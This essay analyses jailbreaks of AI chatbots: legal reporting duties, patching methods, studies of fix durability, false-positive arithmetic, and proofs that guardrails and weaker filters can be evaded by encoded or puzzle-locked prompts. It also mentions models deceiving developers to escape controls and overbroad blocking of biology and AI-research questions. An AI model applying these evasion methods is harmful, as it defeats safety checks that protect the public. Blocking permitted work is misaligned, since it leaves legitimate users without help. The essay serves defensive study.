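Under California's law, signed in September 2025, a jailbreak counts as a critical safety incident only if a disaster follows. The law defines four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic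 risk.

New York came closer to covering jailbreaks. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered critical failures of a developer's technical controls if they were evidence of an increased risk of very serious harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have met that test. The changes agreed when the governor signed the bill that December made the law much more like California's, which emphasizes harm that has already happened.

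None of these definitions would clearly have obliged Anthropic to report Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, because it caused no known harm. A duty to report every jailbreak would overwhelm the authorities with trivial cases, but legislators could require developers to report those above a certain severity, such as CJS-3. They would first need a scale maintained by someone other than the developers.

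## How failures are patched and whether patching can finish

After confirming a jailbreak and rating its severity, a developer has to choose a repair. Some repairs stop a failure within hours but leave the model unchanged, while others change the model and can take months. A developer may therefore limit the damage with a quick fix while it works on changing the model.

### From an off switch to a retrained model

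The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Fix | What it changes | Time to ship | How it can fail | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a feature off | What users can reach | Minutes to hours | The fault returns with the feature | Everyone loses the feature |
| Edit the system prompt | The operator's instructions | Minutes to hours | The model ignores the new line, or users get round it | The line alters unrelated replies |
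| Update a classifier | Which requests and answers get through | Days to weeks | An attack looks harmless to it | False positives |
| Restrict accounts | Who can use the model | Minutes for a suspension, much longer for identity checks | Attackers open or steal other accounts | Innocent people lose access |
| Retrain the model | The model's own tendencies | Weeks to months | The training misses other forms of the attack | Needless refusals, weaker answers |

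A developer can stop a failure by switching off a feature, even without knowing the cause. xAI could stop Grok's hostile replies in July 2025 by disabling its replies on X. A developer can also block most questions on a subject at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In the meantime, people who wanted help with a blood test result got an answer from a weaker model.

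An edited system prompt reaches new conversations almost immediately, but it only gives the model one more instruction to weigh against the rest. After Grok 4 picked up the nickname "MechaHitler" from the web, xAI instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison found that xAI later had to add the words "even when asked". Prompt changes can also cause failures, as happened when old instructions returned to Grok in July 2025.

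Classifiers run separately from the model. SecurityWeek reports Anthropic's argument that getting Fable 5 to answer a request it would normally refuse therefore does not disable them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that classifiers are also much cheaper to change than the model, especially after release. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 less than three weeks after the government's order of 12 June.

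An update can also narrow a classifier that blocks too much. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the list of what to block and allow, asked experts for comments, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. The work took several weeks. In the company's tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many more it misses than the old one.

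Developers need user reports to correct a safeguard's false positives, but users who don't know the safeguard is there may mistake its effects for a poor answer and not report them. Fable 5 launched with safeguards on frontier AI development that users could not see. After criticism from AI researchers, its developer made them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026).

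Restricting access by account helps when the request alone doesn't show whether it is legitimate. A security tester and an intruder may type the same words, and the difference is who they are and whether the network's owner has agreed. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards on some models. Schemes like this favour people with an employer who can vouch for them, and anyone who steals a verified account gets its privileges.

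Retraining is the deepest repair. Xu and colleagues call it durable because the safer behaviour becomes part of the model and adds little overhead to each answer. But it needs a lot of computing power, expertise and good data, and the developer must repeat it for every model. It can also fail subtly if the model learns to recognise the training examples instead of the harm, as GPT-3.5 apparently did with old jailbreaks in November 2023.

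### Learning from a few attacks

Most early research on defences tried to build a model that would resist every attack from the start. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly after seeing a few. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release.

Their experiment tested six kinds of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that checked the user's input. The attacks exploited weaknesses such as poor coverage of encoded requests and long conversations. Each defence learned from one or more successful examples of every kind of attack. It also learned from up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, which another language model wrote using different harmful requests.

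Retraining the input classifier worked best. After it trained on one example of each kind of attack, attacks of those kinds succeeded 99.6% less often. When the team altered the attacks in ways the classifier had not seen, they succeeded 93.6% less often. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests from WildChat, the collection of real conversations. However, it had also trained on harmless requests from WildChat, so it might have done worse on other traffic.

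Using the full set of imitations cut the average rate at which attacks got past the retrained classifier from 12% to about 1.3%, counting both original and altered attacks. A cruder defence, which used rules to search for telltale patterns of text, also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed.

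The altered attacks are a mild test because the researchers had fixed them in advance, whereas a real attacker would probe the updated classifier and adjust. *The Attacker Moves Second* later showed how much difference such adjustment makes. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, when the user already had the answer. They concluded that the approach suits cases where each failure does little harm and may be inadequate where one answer could do serious damage.

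Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 resembles this experiment because the company trained its new classifier on a single report. Anthropic's figure of over 99% corresponds to the experiment's 99.6%, but the company has published no figure for altered attacks to compare with the experiment's 93.6%.

### How long fixes last

No study seems to have followed one patched jailbreak through successive versions of a commercial chatbot. The nearest substitute is a comparison by Luo and Han, who ran the same 19 attacks on six models, old and new. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered at least once. The role-play row gives the highest result among three well-known prompts, with five tries per request. The other rows are based on 36 tries per request.

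| Weakness exploited | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 63% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 26% |
| Willingness to play a character | 64% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 59% |
| Weak refusals in some languages | 95% | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| Attention to a harmless-looking task | 100% | 98% | 60% | 97% | 100% |

OpenAI's repairs appear to have held against at least these versions of the role-play and language attacks. GPT-4o may even treat role-play itself as a warning sign, since plain requests worked better. In the last row, however, a request disguised as part of a harmless-looking task still got through almost every time on GPT-4o, which was released at least a year after researchers learned of this general weakness.

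A fix can also disappear between versions. Meta's Llama 3 was far more vulnerable to role-play than Llama 2. It also answered more plain requests, so Meta may have made the newer model less inclined to refuse in general and lost some protection as a result. Developers can guard against this by saving old jailbreaks and rerunning them before each release, although that only covers the attacks they have saved.

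Luo and Han also compared 15 defences and found that none was consistently the best. Well-chosen combinations, such as checking both the input and the output, gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. They tested only single-message attacks, so their results don't show how well the combinations would work in the long conversations that many models handle badly.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

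A newer kind of retraining teaches a model to think about its safety rules before it answers. The developer trains the model on the text of the rules and then rewards it for working out which apply. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment.

In principle, this addresses both weaknesses that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023. A model that first works out what an oddly written request means can apply a rule it learned from ordinary prose. It can also settle a conflict between helping and refusing before it starts the answer, so less depends on how the answer begins.

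The public evidence is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did well overall in Xu and colleagues' tests, but it differs from the other models in many ways besides its reasoning. Requests disguised as harmless tasks still usually succeeded. If the model misreads what the user wants, it will apply the wrong rule however carefully it reasons. Luo and Han switched reasoning off in their tests, so their results don't help here.

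The repair also made a new attack possible, the imitation reasoning used in the experiments on role confusion. Leading closed models now mostly resist it. Patching typically proceeds this way, with one repair creating a weakness that the next has to fix.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else, which sounds excellent. It stops

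1,000 × 0.99 = 990 attacks

and blocks

9,999,000 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000 harmless requests.

Only about 2% of the requests the classifier blocks are attacks. It is right 99.5% of the time, but harmless requests outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate makes it block far more harmless requests than attacks.

The example assumes a classifier more accurate than some research detectors. Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 but wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table applies those rates to the same traffic. It also shows the result if the example's classifier sent everything it flagged to a second classifier with the same error rates.

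| Classifier | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 990 | 49,995 | 51 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5% | 950 | 499,950 | 526 |
| Two of the first kind in sequence | 980 | 250 | 0.3 |

The last row shows why checking suspicious requests twice, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, is appealing. But the row assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and they often won't. Zhang and colleagues describe harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. A question like that could easily mislead both.

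False positives can add up over many patches, even if each patch adds only a few. If each of ten updates wrongly blocks another 0.1% of harmless traffic, the rate in the example rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the classifier blocks about 150,000 harmless requests instead of 50,000. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives as the company adapts its classifiers to new threats. Developers can reverse some of this increase, as Anthropic did in biology, but only with further work on each subject.

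The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the request is blocked. A nurse who gets a flat refusal may stop looking for an answer, but a reply from a slightly weaker model may be good enough. This is a strong argument for Anthropic's practice of passing blocked requests to another model, provided that the other model can't do the dangerous thing either. The harm from a missed attack varies far more. Missing ten requests for a working biological weapon could matter more than all 50,000 false positives, while missing ten for rude jokes hardly matters.

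### A proof that some prompt will work

Better classifiers and training can improve these numbers. Several mathematical results address whether they could ever reach zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part *P*₊ and a badly behaved part *P*₋:

*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊.

Here *α* is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes *α* small. The prompt then shifts the balance, because text that the bad part would be more likely to write counts as evidence that the bad part is "speaking". If the two parts stay different enough, each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by roughly a fixed factor, *e*^*β*. After *n* sentences the odds are about

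[*α* / (1 − *α*)] × *e*^(*βn*).

Suppose the odds start at one in a million and each sentence multiplies them by four. After ten sentences they are

4¹⁰ / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.05,

or about even. After 13 sentences they are about 67 to 1.

The theorem states that if *α* is above zero and the two parts remain distinguishable, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. It also gives a length that is enough:

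*n* = (1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4),

where *ε* is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad part. The logarithm is bad news for defenders. With a factor of four per sentence, safety training that makes the bad part a thousand times less likely adds only about five sentences to the prompt.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. A protective system prompt forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Generating many answers and choosing the best-behaved one helps less, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text and shifts the odds back towards good behaviour, so the attacker needs more text in total.

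In experiments with Llama 2 13B Chat, about three sentences were enough to make the model express disagreeable attitudes, and the default system prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence. The researchers also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer (a smaller *α* in the formula) but easier to tell apart from good behaviour (a larger *β*), and these effects partly cancel out. They offer this only as a conjecture.

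The theorem's assumptions leave defenders some options. It treats a model as a mixture of a good part and a bad part, but nobody can cleanly separate a real model this way, and the experiments had to use a specially trained substitute for the bad part. The theorem also defines bad behaviour by the model's next sentence, and a disagreeable sentence is much easier to produce than pages of accurate technical instructions. It does not cover behaviour whose probability is exactly zero, although no known training method guarantees that. Finally, it applies only to the model itself, and a provider can also add a classifier, limit the length of prompts or suspend an account partway through an attack.

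### Filters that are weaker than the model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem would not apply to a classifier, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that classifiers have their own limits. Providers want a classifier that runs much faster than the model it protects. If the classifier were as powerful as the model, it would roughly double the cost of each answer, and the provider would have to make sure the classifier itself was safe.

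Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing that running more machines at once cannot shorten. Suppose a harmful instruction is locked inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The filter cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must either let both through or block both. The proof shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a matching source of harmful prompts such that any filter much faster than the model will fail to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

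Checking the output instead gives the filter more information. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Their second main result concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. For some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can reliably spot the harmful answers, even one that runs for longer than the model.

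Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions that most experts accept but nobody has proved. They also show only that such models exist, and the team concedes that the model in its main proof is contrived. That model solves time-lock puzzles and obeys the instructions inside, which ChatGPT was not built to do. The team replies that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. Its example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed only theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

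Quanta Magazine reports that within months, in October 2025, researchers led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley used a simpler version to get forbidden answers from Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They wrote requests in a form that the models could decode but their filters could not. The attack needed no real cryptography and exploited the gap in ability between filter and model that Wei and colleagues had warned about in 2023.

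The theorems apply to filters that cannot see inside the model. Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers avoid part of that restriction by reading the model's activations, which may contain traces of a request's meaning if the model has decoded it. This design is a sensible response to Ball and colleagues' argument, though nobody has proved that it is enough.

In June 2026 NIST announced a third, more widely publicized result, a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

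The proof supports less than the announcement suggests. It shows that a guardrail cannot verify a certain statement about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt. But a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length, and one that blocked every prompt would stop every attack. Vassilev concludes that a jailbreak is guaranteed, but doesn't show why this follows from the unverifiable statement. His practical point is sounder. Real chatbots accept prompts so long that no organisation could test every possible one, and ordinary language offers endless ways to disguise an intention.

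### The price of the next jailbreak

A jailbreak prompt can be proven to exist and still be hard to find. Similarly, every online account has a password that opens it, but the account is secure if nobody can find the password in a reasonable time. Vassilev makes the same point about his own theorem, which does not give attackers a method for finding the prompt. NIST describes the aim as making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. Anthropic considers full robustness probably impossible and likewise wants jailbreaks to take a lot of resources.

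A rough condition for an attack to be worthwhile is

*v* × *t* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of finding a jailbreak, *v* is its value to the attacker per day and *t* is the number of days before the developer patches it. If a criminal spends $10,000 on a method that earns $1,000 a day, the method has to survive for more than ten days to pay. Better safeguards raise *c*, and faster patching lowers *t*. The developer can win against this criminal without ever reaching the last jailbreak.

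The best case for defenders starts with their ability to see attacks on their own systems, suspend the attackers and change the safeguards overnight, whereas the theorems mostly concern a defence that doesn't change. Jailbreaking has also become harder in practice, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it jailbroke two leading systems released six months apart. Providers also have many chances to notice a long criminal project. AI can help with the repairs too, as Peng and colleagues' machine-written imitations of attacks did.

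The strongest counterargument is that comparing chatbots to passwords makes them look more secure than they are. An attacker can learn something from each refusal, whereas a wrong guess at a random password reveals nothing about the right one. The attacker also needs only one gap, while the defender has to close them all without blocking ordinary users. Automation can lower *c* while developers are trying to raise it, and the Institute has already automated part of the search. Even if expensive experts are needed to discover a method, others can use it for almost nothing once somebody posts it. Xu and colleagues found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, and suggest that attacks are easier to devise.

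The condition also fits some attackers badly. Many of the people who jailbroke ChatGPT in its first months did it for fun, so making jailbreaks harder may have attracted them. Fast patching does little against someone who needs only one answer, because that person has finished before the patch arrives.

Continual patching looks like a workable defence against fraud, spam and abusive posts, where harm builds up over many requests. Email providers manage spam in the same way, without ever eliminating it. Patching is a much weaker defence against biological weapons, where the developer has to find serious jailbreaks before anyone else does. Anthropic says this is its aim, and in June 2026 it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. NIST advises organisations to assume that some attack will succeed, and to plan to limit the damage and recover quickly.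 That works for a hijacked shopping agent, because a bank can reverse its purchases, but instructions for making a weapon can't be recalled once someone has read them.
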